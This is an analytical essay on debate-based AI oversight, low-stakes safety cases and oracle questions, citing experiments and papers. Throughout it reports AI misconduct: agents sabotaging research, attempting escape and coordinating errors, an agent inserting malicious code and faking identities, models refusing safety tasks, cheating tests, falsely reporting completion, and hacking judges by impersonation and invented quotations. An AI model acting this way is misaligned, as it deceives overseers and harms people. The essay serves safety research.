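ε′ may be larger than the judge's own error rate. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training, so that only systematic ones matter. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a pair of debaters answers a series of yes-or-no questions and sees the judge's verdict on each debate, but never learns the true answers. Suppose that with a perfect judge the best strategy makes at most d mistakes in total. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some problems, a judge who gives m wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes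 proportional to m × d.

In ordinary online learning, if a learner sees the true answers except in m corrupted cases, its error rate can eventually fall to the rate of corruption. In debate, the AI's error rate might never fall as low as the judge's. With d = 50, a judge who is wrong once in 1,000 debates could leave the AI wrong about once in 20 questions, ignoring constants.

Even a perfect judge may not be enough. Lechner and colleagues constructed a problem in which debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, while debaters who each minimise their own worst-case regret can be wrong on half of all questions, however long they continue. Regret is how much worse a debater does than it could have done. Christiano's bound requires the loss per decision to fall towards zero, which does not happen in this example.

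These are worst cases, constructed to show what can go wrong, and the problems may be milder for real research questions. Experiments have been more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate kept a judge robust throughout training. Even so, the theory implies that developers cannot just measure a judge's error rate and use it as ε′.

### Can the AI take enough bad actions?

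For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. They consider three such outcomes (sabotaged research, malicious code leaving the datacentre, and the AI itself escaping) but work through only the first. To sabotage research, the agent might fake data, run misleading experiments or put false claims in the final paper. Each action would have to look innocent enough for debate to miss it, and the paper would have to pass the final check.

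Since nobody can tell where the judge fails, they cautiously treat every remaining error as though a hostile and highly competent AI had chosen it. They then argue that sabotage would take some number Z of bad actions, and that the agent cannot take that many in one run. As evidence, they propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate and the total number of actions.

They give no figures, so the numbers in this example are not theirs. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.001 and Z is 50. The expected number of bad actions is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, well below 50. If each action has the same chance of being bad, independently of the others, the chance of 50 or more bad actions is about 1 in 10^19, so sabotage would practically never happen.

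That figure depends almost entirely on assuming that bad actions occur independently. Suppose instead that the agent behaves perfectly in 80 per cent of runs and takes exactly 50 bad actions in each of the other 20 per cent. It still averages 10 bad actions per run, an error rate of 0.001, but its sabotage succeeds in one run out of five. At two 12-hour runs a day, that would be once every two and a half days on average.

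An average error rate cannot rule this out. By Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, the chance of at least Z bad actions is at most the expected number divided by Z. Here that is 10/50, or 20 per cent, and the agent just described has exactly that chance. To guarantee a chance below one in a million this way, the developers would need an average error rate of 5 in a billion.

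A stronger version of claim 3 would close the gap: if retraining kept the share of bad actions below 0.001 in every run, no run could contain more than 10 bad actions, so 50 would be impossible. But retraining responds to the errors that debate catches, and the errors that matter here are the ones debate misses. The agent also has hours to carry out a plan, so the assumption of independence is weakest within a run, where the argument most depends on it.

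Buhl and colleagues recognise some of this danger. They note that resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from accumulating across runs, but that the AI might interfere with the resets. Copies of one AI might coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the others will do. Further training could also make the AI more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer actions. The AI might also mislead researchers over a long period with technically true statements.

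Their institute, UK AISI, described the general problem in its alignment team's research agenda the same month. Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced AI controls when they happen.

Bad actions have clustered in practice. In a 2026 incident report, UK AISI described a hacking test that it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an AI took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the 19 actions had occurred independently across the runs, they would have appeared in about 18 runs rather than 10. Differences between the models explain part of the clustering, and a hacking test differs from a research project. But the most serious case shows why independence is a poor assumption.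 An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake online identities to help get that code approved.

### When the stakes are not low

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. It lacks a guarantee against exploration hacking, and they expect getting accurate judgements from people to be one of the hardest parts. They also think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. In a high-stakes setting, claim 4 fails by definition, and claim 3 fails because one error could do the damage before any retraining.

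One of their two tentative ideas for extending the argument is to apply the training to candidate actions before the AI carries any of them out. Bad candidates would then do no harm, and generating many candidates could reduce the expected loss further, although this would only partly repair claim 4.

The other is to identify the situations in which the AI would behave differently, perhaps by studying its internal workings, and to train it on them in advance. Developers need something similar to detect exploration hacking, so solving that problem might help with this one. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that people may be more likely to notice more serious errors, in which case the remaining errors would be minor. They are far from confident in any of this. A hostile AI would also have a strong reason to look for serious errors that people would miss.

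UK AISI's agenda adds the idea of averaging over many outputs, so that nobody acts on any single response. This would dilute an occasional dishonest answer, but it would not remove an error that most answers share.

If the method cannot cover the most dangerous systems, its main use may be getting help from weaker ones. Buhl and colleagues hope that early AIs, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed to make later ones safe. Each action in that research might have low stakes even though the research as a whole is extremely important.

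The institute has since tested current models for the kind of sabotage that the sketch is meant to prevent. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four leading models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotaged safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused safety-related tasks. Refusals slow the work, but the developers can see them, unlike faked results. The finding is reassuring about those four models, but it is weaker evidence about a future AI that could recognise a test and wait until it was over to sabotage anything.

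Three of the sketch's four authors also contributed to a later paper from the same institute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI-produced alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if no AI ever plans sabotage. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people can spot. The paper reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished 29 per cent of the time. These figures are far above 0.001, though they are not overall error rates, because the tasks invite cheating.

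Errors can also enter when people combine results. Suppose an AI produces ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is safe. Together they would be persuasive if they were independent, but a mistaken assumption shared by all ten would undermine them all. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method, including debate, combines evidence of this kind satisfactorily. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports more success with ten measurable alignment failures, but warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

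This objection weakens the claim that alignment research is a low-stakes use of AI. In most fields, researchers discover and correct a mistake when a later experiment fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks this safe feedback loop, because its final product is a judgement about whether to release a more powerful AI. If that judgement is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The release decision has high stakes even though each of the thousands of research steps behind it may have low stakes, and retraining the AI that did the research would come too late.

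## The case that low impact is a cheap answer

Retraining reduces losses only if somebody can tell the AI's good decisions from its bad ones, and keeping the stakes low doesn't help anyone do so. People who agree with Kovařík that low impact "feels like a cheating answer" begin with this problem. If people ask only questions whose answers hardly matter, debate may still produce bad answers as often as before.

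### Why the word "cheating" fits

Kovařík called the reason trivial but did not otherwise explain the word. The reason is trivial because it follows from the definition of impact, whoever or whatever gives the answer. If the company ordering office chairs drew the supplier's name from a hat instead of asking its AI, it still could not lose more than £1,000. The limit is therefore no evidence that the AI is better than a random draw, or that debate would improve the AI.

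People who favour limiting impact see the same fact as a strength, partly because they are solving a different problem. Someone who has to use an untrustworthy AI tomorrow wants to know how much they could lose, and they can work that out from the limit. Kovařík wanted to find the largest class of questions on which people can trust debate. Adding thousands of trivial questions would enlarge that class without making debate more useful.

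### A limit on harm is also a limit on benefit

Kovařík did not work out what users give up for this kind of safety, but it follows from the definition of stakes. Suppose an answer affects the world only by influencing a choice among options, and that the user has a default, the option they would choose without asking. The most the answer can help, B, is the gap between the best option and the default. The most it can harm, H, is the gap between the default and the worst option. B and H add up to the stakes, L, which is the gap between the best and worst options. Users who keep L low to limit the harm therefore also limit the benefit.

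Say that the best chair supplier would save the company £100 compared with its usual one, and the worst would cost it an extra £900. Then B = 100, H = 900 and L = 1,000. To keep the sums simple, assume that a good answer always names the best supplier and a bad one always names the worst. If p is the probability of a bad answer, the expected gain from asking is

(1 − p) × B − p × H = B − p × L.

The term p × L is the expected loss that a limit on stakes is meant to reduce. B is what the user gets in return for risking that loss. Asking is worthwhile when the result is positive, that is, when p is below B/(B + H). For the chairs, that threshold is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent.

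If we divide the amounts by 1,000, so that the company is ordering a few pencils, then B is 10p, H is 90p, and the threshold is still 10 per cent.

| Order | Most it can help | Most it can harm | Expected gain if p = 5% | Expected gain if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | £100 | £900 | £50 | −£100 |
| Pencils | 10p | 90p | 5p | −10p |

Lowering the stakes shrinks the possible gains and losses by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether a bet is good or bad. If an AI is too unreliable to help with the chairs, it is also too unreliable to help with the pencils.

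Once asking has a cost, the AI has to be slightly more reliable for smaller questions to be worth asking. If reading the answer takes 5p worth of somebody's time, the threshold for the pencils falls to 5 per cent, while the threshold for the chairs barely changes.

Medicine has a well-known rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). If B = 100 and H = 900, the threshold is 90 per cent, so the chance that the patient is healthy must be below 10 per cent. Only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, so a mild drug for a mild illness can have the same threshold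 as a dangerous drug for a deadly one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an extreme case of the link between harm and benefit in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an AI is buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody ever goes near it, it is safe but useless. Suppose its makers then let it talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting new technology. Alice will have to build things she does not fully understand, so in effect the AI will act on the world through her. They conclude that people lose the safety once they let an AI affect the world in order to use it.

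This is a good argument that large benefits require large stakes, but it does not show that the ratio of H to B is equally unfavorable for every question. H might be nine times B for one question and a hundredth of B for another, so the two questions would have very different thresholds.

### The four examples on both axes

Kovařík's four example questions show that the impact of an answer has little to do with how likely it is to be bad. Kovařík rated only the likelihood, so the impact column here is a rough judgement added for comparison.

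| Question | Likelihood of a bad answer (Kovařík) | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Low, and many such questions "definitely safe" | Usually small outside mathematics |
| A reasonable way of curing cancer | Fairly low | Very large |
| The best place for Kovařík's holiday | High | Small |
| How people should decide on the future of the universe | High | As large as possible |

The holiday question is the clearest case, because it is minor yet "very likely unsafe". If users insisted on both low impact and a low likelihood of a bad answer, they could ask only one of the four questions, the one asking for a proof, and only if the proof were of modest importance.

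The threshold suggests that asking about the holiday would be reasonable anyway. If the best destination is about as much better than Kovařík's own choice as the worst is worse, then B = H, and asking is worthwhile as long as the answer is right more than half the time. When the question is about the future of the universe, a bad answer could forfeit almost everything, while a good one might only slightly improve on what careful people would have decided by themselves. If H were 999,999 times B, asking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a bad answer were below one in a million.

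The stakes of a cure for cancer are very high, but doctors would test a proposed treatment on a few patients before giving it to everyone. Most bad answers would fail at that stage, which greatly reduces H and leaves B almost unchanged.

In mathematics, a computer can even check a proof before anyone relies on it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. It was too long for anyone to judge by reading. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that, the day after its release,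 two independent groups said they had "full confidence" in it.

Mathematicians stood to gain a great deal from the proof, since many other results hold only if the hypothesis is true. If the proof had been wrong, the checkers would have rejected it, and the main loss would have been the time spent checking. The question was safe to ask because people were very unlikely to accept a bad answer. Limiting impact did nothing to make it safer, which supports Kovařík's view that likelihood is more interesting than impact.

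Neither axis covers what an AI might do while looking for the answer. Understanding AI describes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. This harm could occur even if the final proof were flawless. Kovařík had set such dangers aside.

### A contest for safe and useful questions

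In 2019, Armstrong's *Contest* tested how much people could get from an oracle if they had to ask safely. It offered $350 each for the best question to a counterfactual oracle and the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 to share among interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how to calculate the reward by the end of it. They also had to justify any use of several oracles on one problem.

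One entrant asked how capable an oracle to assume. Armstrong replied that the ideal entry would have huge benefits, complete safety and minimal assumptions, but that realistically "there will be a tradeoff between assumptions and impact".

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for a group of entries. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, during some future period. Usually people read the prediction and get the research early. Occasionally a random event hides the prediction. People then wait for the real posts to appear and reward the oracle according to how closely its prediction matches the posts readers rated highest. Only these hidden predictions earn a reward, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

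Armstrong wrote that the best counterfactual entries used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved if they had done it. This could be very valuable, but an accurate prediction of people's work will not contain a solution they would never have found.

Wei Dai and William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. In Wei Dai's entry, the oracle says where police should look for evidence of the most serious crime that someone is planning or committing. It can name only a location and a type of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history. If the police find enough evidence, they search more thoroughly, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be.

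William_S suggested using the oracle to criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one and the people pick another at random. They spend a fixed time thinking about both, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful.

In both entries the oracle only suggests where to look, and people then look for themselves. A bad answer mostly wastes their time, while a good one could prevent a terrible crime or reveal a fatal flaw. If the wasted time is a loss of 1 and the discovery a gain of 99, asking is worthwhile even if the oracle is wrong 98 per cent of the time. A question with considerable stakes can therefore be worth asking, provided people find out whether the answer was good before they do anything drastic.

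These figures make the crime entry look better than it is, because a needless search also harms the person whose home or browser the police search. Wei Dai acknowledged that the scheme could be used for a "minimally intrusive police state".

The entries also don't give people a way to recognise a good answer. In William_S's scheme, the oracle does best by choosing whatever line of criticism people will consider useful. Another entrant proposed an oracle that would pick the paragraph of a research proposal most worth investigating, but admitted that it would aim for apparent insight, which may differ from actual insight. Kovařík's pancake oracle had the same fault. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers makes this fault less dangerous but doesn't correct it.

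The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to a commenter called cousin_it for finding a flaw in counterfactual oracles. Suppose one oracle predicts what people will write next week. By then, those people may be repeating what a second oracle has predicted for the week after, and so on. If a hostile AI emerges at the far end of this chain, it could send messages back along the chain that help create it. At first, cousin_it concluded that nobody should use counterfactual oracles that can write long answers. Wei Dai thought this went too far, since they might still sometimes be the best option. Another possible precaution came out of the discussion, which was to stop using oracles for N days whenever the prediction of an oracle that looks N days ahead goes unread.

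A $1,000 contest run in a comment thread cannot establish the limits of what safe questions can achieve. But the winning ideas fit the argument about a trade-off between safety and usefulness fairly well. The potentially most useful entries relied on strong assumptions about the oracle's motives, or on people being able to recognise a good answer after it was given.

### Could a harmless question ever be decisive?

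Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any narrow use of AI would be enough to matter. They believe that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, so they think a safe use of AI is worth pursuing only if it stops other developers from building a dangerous AI.

*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, another part of the supplement, considers an AI that only proves mathematical statements, with a trusted program to check the proofs. It asks which statement this AI could prove that would stop somebody else's AI from acquiring a biology laboratory. "This AI is safe" is not a mathematical statement, and anyone who could turn it into one would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof. The supplement also reports the reply that every country could ban all AIs except theorem provers, and answers that all of the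 safety would then come from the ban.

They compare such proposals to a shell game. The proposer describes an AI confined to a narrow domain when discussing danger, but when discussing benefits, says the same AI will somehow produce a result that changes the world. They say they have found no plan that is both narrow and effective, and suspect this is not a coincidence. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, was very narrow and had little economic effect, whereas ChatGPT was general and had a large one.

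*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* challenges this conclusion. It suggests confining an untrusted AI and using interactive proofs to have it solve problems that people can specify mathematically. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a much stronger prover and is very likely to catch a false claim, so people would not need to trust the AI. The post argues that this approach could be enough to stop others from building unaligned AI, but people would still have to find a mathematical problem whose solution has that effect.

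By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would achieve nothing, since it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. That standard is too strict for deciding whether to ask an AI an ordinary question. A better battery or a faster way to find software bugs is worth having even if it leaves the danger from other AIs unchanged.

Their other, stronger objection is that an AI may need dangerous abilities to answer a question whose answer is harmless. When Alpöge announced the proof, Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of 15 per cent enriched uranium. He was worried about what else a system that could find the proof might be able to do. Understanding AI points out that the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle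 to plan a wedding. In either case, knowing that the proof is harmless doesn't help much in judging how dangerous the system is.

### When lower stakes improve the bet

The threshold stays at 10 per cent only if a loss of £900 is exactly nine times as bad as a gain of £100 is good. For a company with only £900 in the bank, the loss is worse than that, because a single bad answer could bankrupt it. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for something similar by letting patients give harm more weight than benefit. If the company gives the harm from a bad chair order ten times the weight, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. A loss of 90p needs no extra weight, so the threshold for the pencils stays at 10 per cent. An AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time is then good enough for the pencils but not for the chairs, so scale matters when losses are irreversible.

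Dividing a large bet into many small ones also makes the result more predictable. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 50 chair orders and 50,000 pencil orders have the same expected gain, £2,500. If the errors are independent, the actual gain will typically differ from this by about £1,500 for the chairs and £50 for the pencils. The company with £900 runs a real risk of going bankrupt during the chair orders and almost none during the pencil orders. A flaw that affected every answer, or an AI that coordinated its errors, would remove most of this advantage.

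A further reply is that people can correct small mistakes and keep small successes. Suppose a courier asks an AI for a better delivery route. A good route saves £1 a day and a bad one costs an extra £9 a day. If the courier had to commit to the new route for 100 days, B would be £100, H would be £900, and the threshold would be 10 per cent again. But the courier can try the route for one day and go back to the old one if it is slow, so H falls to £9, B is still £100, and the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. Low stakes make this trial possible because the courier can afford to lose £9. Christiano's argument about retraining similarly relies on surviving mistakes long enough to learn from them.

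The courier knows by evening whether the route was slow, but other errors last much longer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in fields such as psychology. If nobody notices that an answer was bad, the harm it does builds up just as the benefits of a good answer do.

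The most ambitious reply is that people could divide important work into low-stakes steps, as Buhl and colleagues hope to do with alignment research. Their example tasks would each take a person about 5 to 15 days, so one bad result need not ruin the whole programme. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* offers some evidence that AI can do useful parts of this work. In that study, AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, and the researchers measured the results with public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the AI systems had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A bad proposal only got a low score, and the researchers could discard it.

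Some research is harder to divide this neatly. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Dividing a fuzzy task often produces more fuzzy tasks, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They think dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they do not know how often this is true of AI safety research. Buhl and colleagues add that debaters may find it hard to defend good research taste with step-by-step arguments, because researchers acquire it by seeing many examples.

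Small steps therefore still need a reliable judge, unless a computer or a quick trial can show which ones went wrong. Researchers have made some progress on methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

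## How likely debate is to produce a bad answer

If debate almost never produced a bad answer, nobody would need to keep the stakes low. In 2020, Kovařík could only rank questions by intuition, from mathematical proofs as the safest to vague questions as the least safe. Researchers have since measured how often answers are wrong for several kinds of question, and the results broadly support that ranking, although debate does little to make the safest answers safe.

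### Answers that a computer can check

Lean, the language of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, shows how reliable an answer can be when no person has to judge it. The author states the theorem in Lean and then gives a proof, in which each step must follow from definitions, axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. Nobody can flatter, confuse or tire out the kernel, so it makes no difference whether the proof comes from a careful mathematician or a hostile AI.

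An accepted proof guarantees that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. Lean's kernel could have a bug, but people can run the proof through independently written checkers. A proof could also rely on an extra assumption, but Lean can list every assumption the proof uses.

The remaining danger is that the theorem in Lean is not the one people had in mind. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could prove the wrong claim. People have to catch such mistakes themselves, but they only need to read the theorem and its definitions. The Riemann hypothesis itself takes a few lines to state.

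Proofs that no computer has checked are less reliable. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level problems that leading mathematicians devised to test AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct. The company had been confident in another that was wrong, and specialists were still reviewing several more. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American (2026) that the company takes responsibility for its mathematical results and meets "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians", though those standards depend on other mathematicians finding the errors.

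Software tests fall somewhere in between. They are automatic, but they cover only some of the possible inputs and can themselves be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe how debates about code exposed tests that did not match the written description of the task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that AI systems also sometimes cheat by editing the tests so that they always pass.

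### Questions that people have to judge

Debate is meant for questions that have no such check. The early evidence was mixed. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later debates helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, but the benefit may have come only from the quotations.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a case closer to the intended use, in which the debaters know more than the judge but have no secret text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus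 4.5 then debated each pair, one arguing for each statement. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

The study recruited 507 people online across five experiments. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. They chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

Among people who judged a debate alone, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered questions, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Debate therefore helped, but guessing would be right half the time, and 42 per cent of the judges still chose the false statement after hearing a strong AI argue against it.

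Combining judgements improved accuracy. When small groups voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident members, 65.3 per cent of the groups were right. Confident judges also did better, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. Raising the cut-off to 85 added only one percentage point, and only 27.6 per cent of judgements met it. Acting only on confident verdicts would avoid many bad answers, but about a quarter of those verdicts would still be wrong.

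### When the judge is a weaker AI

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like to use AI judges for most debates. Carro and colleagues found that this does not reliably work. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges' training data probably included many of the facts, so the judges had less to learn from a debate. Even with debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than the people whom debate had helped.

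Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong AI proposed and defended a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could not run the tests that determined correctness. For comparison, the same judge also assessed solutions after hearing only the proposer's defence.

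The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In training, approving a wrong solution does more damage than rejecting a right one.

In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could add little. The judges also did less of the work themselves when they had a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 31 per cent with one.

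Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest checking in advance whether the critic beats the judge. This check requires questions with known answers, which developers have for programming puzzles but not for research plans or government policies. The study did not test open-ended tasks.

Judges can be less accurate after a debate than after reading two independent arguments. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong AIs disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak AI judges got 49.2 per cent right after a debate and 57.0 per cent after reading the two AIs' independent arguments. When the AIs instead worked together to resolve their disagreement, the judges got 62.1 per cent right. Always choosing the answer of the stronger AI in each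 pair would have got about 64.6 per cent right.

The collaborative method also removes the protection that competition is supposed to provide. The AIs agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are mostly honest. If both AIs tried to mislead the judge, such a trusting judge would offer little protection.

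### Widening the gap in ability

The judges in these experiments were weaker than the debaters, but a person judging a superhuman AI would face a larger gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the size of the gap matters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games in 11.

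Engels and colleagues had many models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape an overseer, including a debate before a judge. They fitted curves to the results, then calculated how often a weaker overseer would succeed if it supervised the strongest AI through a chain of intermediate ones. With a 400-point gap between the two, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, such as finding malicious code hidden in a program, it would succeed between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent of the time. Success generally fell as the gap grew.

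They also found that, in debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. That would mean developers could improve debate just by finding better judges. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and such training might teach an AI to exploit a judge.

### What debaters learn when they train to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers did train the debaters. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI learns to exploit mistakes in how it is scored. One model, playing Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model judged whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the first model also played Bob, who criticised each solution before the judge voted eight times. If six of those votes went to Alice,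 she received a score of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. She inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she did this about 90 per cent of the time. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and Alice's accuracy held up.

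| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

About a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong after training with debate. She would have got nearly as many wrong if the researchers had scored her against the correct answers instead, because the problems were hard for her. Better judging could therefore remove only a small part of these errors.

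The judge held up only because the researchers restricted the debate. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless somebody restricts them. Kovařík assumed that nobody would hack the judge when claiming that low-impact questions are inherently safer, and this experiment shows that developers have to work to make that assumption true.

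When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob began to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply recovered most of the lost accuracy, though she also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

### A perfect judge who runs out of patience

Some errors would remain even if nobody lied and the judge reasoned perfectly. In Kovařík and Carey's 2019 model, this is because debate is only as accurate as its most persuasive answer. They point out that in algebra or the board game Go, the most persuasive answer is also the right one. That may not hold for choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy.

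In the simplest version of the model, a list of facts describes the world completely, and the answer to any question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each for N rounds, and they cannot lie. The judge updates correctly on each fact, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Debate finds the truth if the answer depends on N facts or fewer, because either debater alone can reveal them all. Kovařík and Carey proved that with one more fact, the error can be as large as possible.

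For example, suppose the question is how likely it is that all 12 valves in a machine work. All 12 do, but the judge initially thinks each has an even chance of working. Each debater can show the judge nine facts. The honest debater shows that nine of the valves work, while the opponent presents irrelevant facts about the machine's paint. The judge then thinks the chance that the remaining three valves all work is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. So a debater who answers "one in eight" beats one who gives the true answer, "certain".

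Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They describe two other kinds that debate handles badly:

- **Unstable debates** concern questions where each new fact can reverse the answer, such as whether an odd or even number of switches are on. The judge knows nothing useful until the last switch.
- **Distracting evidence** lets a debater waste the opponent's time. The debater reveals a problem that looks fatal, and the opponent must spend a turn revealing the fix. Enough of these problems will use up the judge's patience.

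They also suggest a warning sign that people could check without knowing the right answer. If swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can also be far from the truth when the order makes no difference, as in the valve example, where the winning answer is badly wrong.

Real judges can ask questions, and real debaters can summarise many facts in one sentence, so these limits may be less severe in practice. Longer debates would help too, if the judge could follow them.

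### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Kovařík and Carey's debaters know every fact, but real debaters have limited knowledge and computing power, so a dishonest one can also win with an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, and Bob knows that its conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. If the rules make him point to one, he can only guess. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that such arguments turned up in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

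One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form that people can check, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge only has to examine a small part of the argument. Prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues hoped to rely on, keeps that advantage by having Bob give a probability for each of Alice's smaller claims. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

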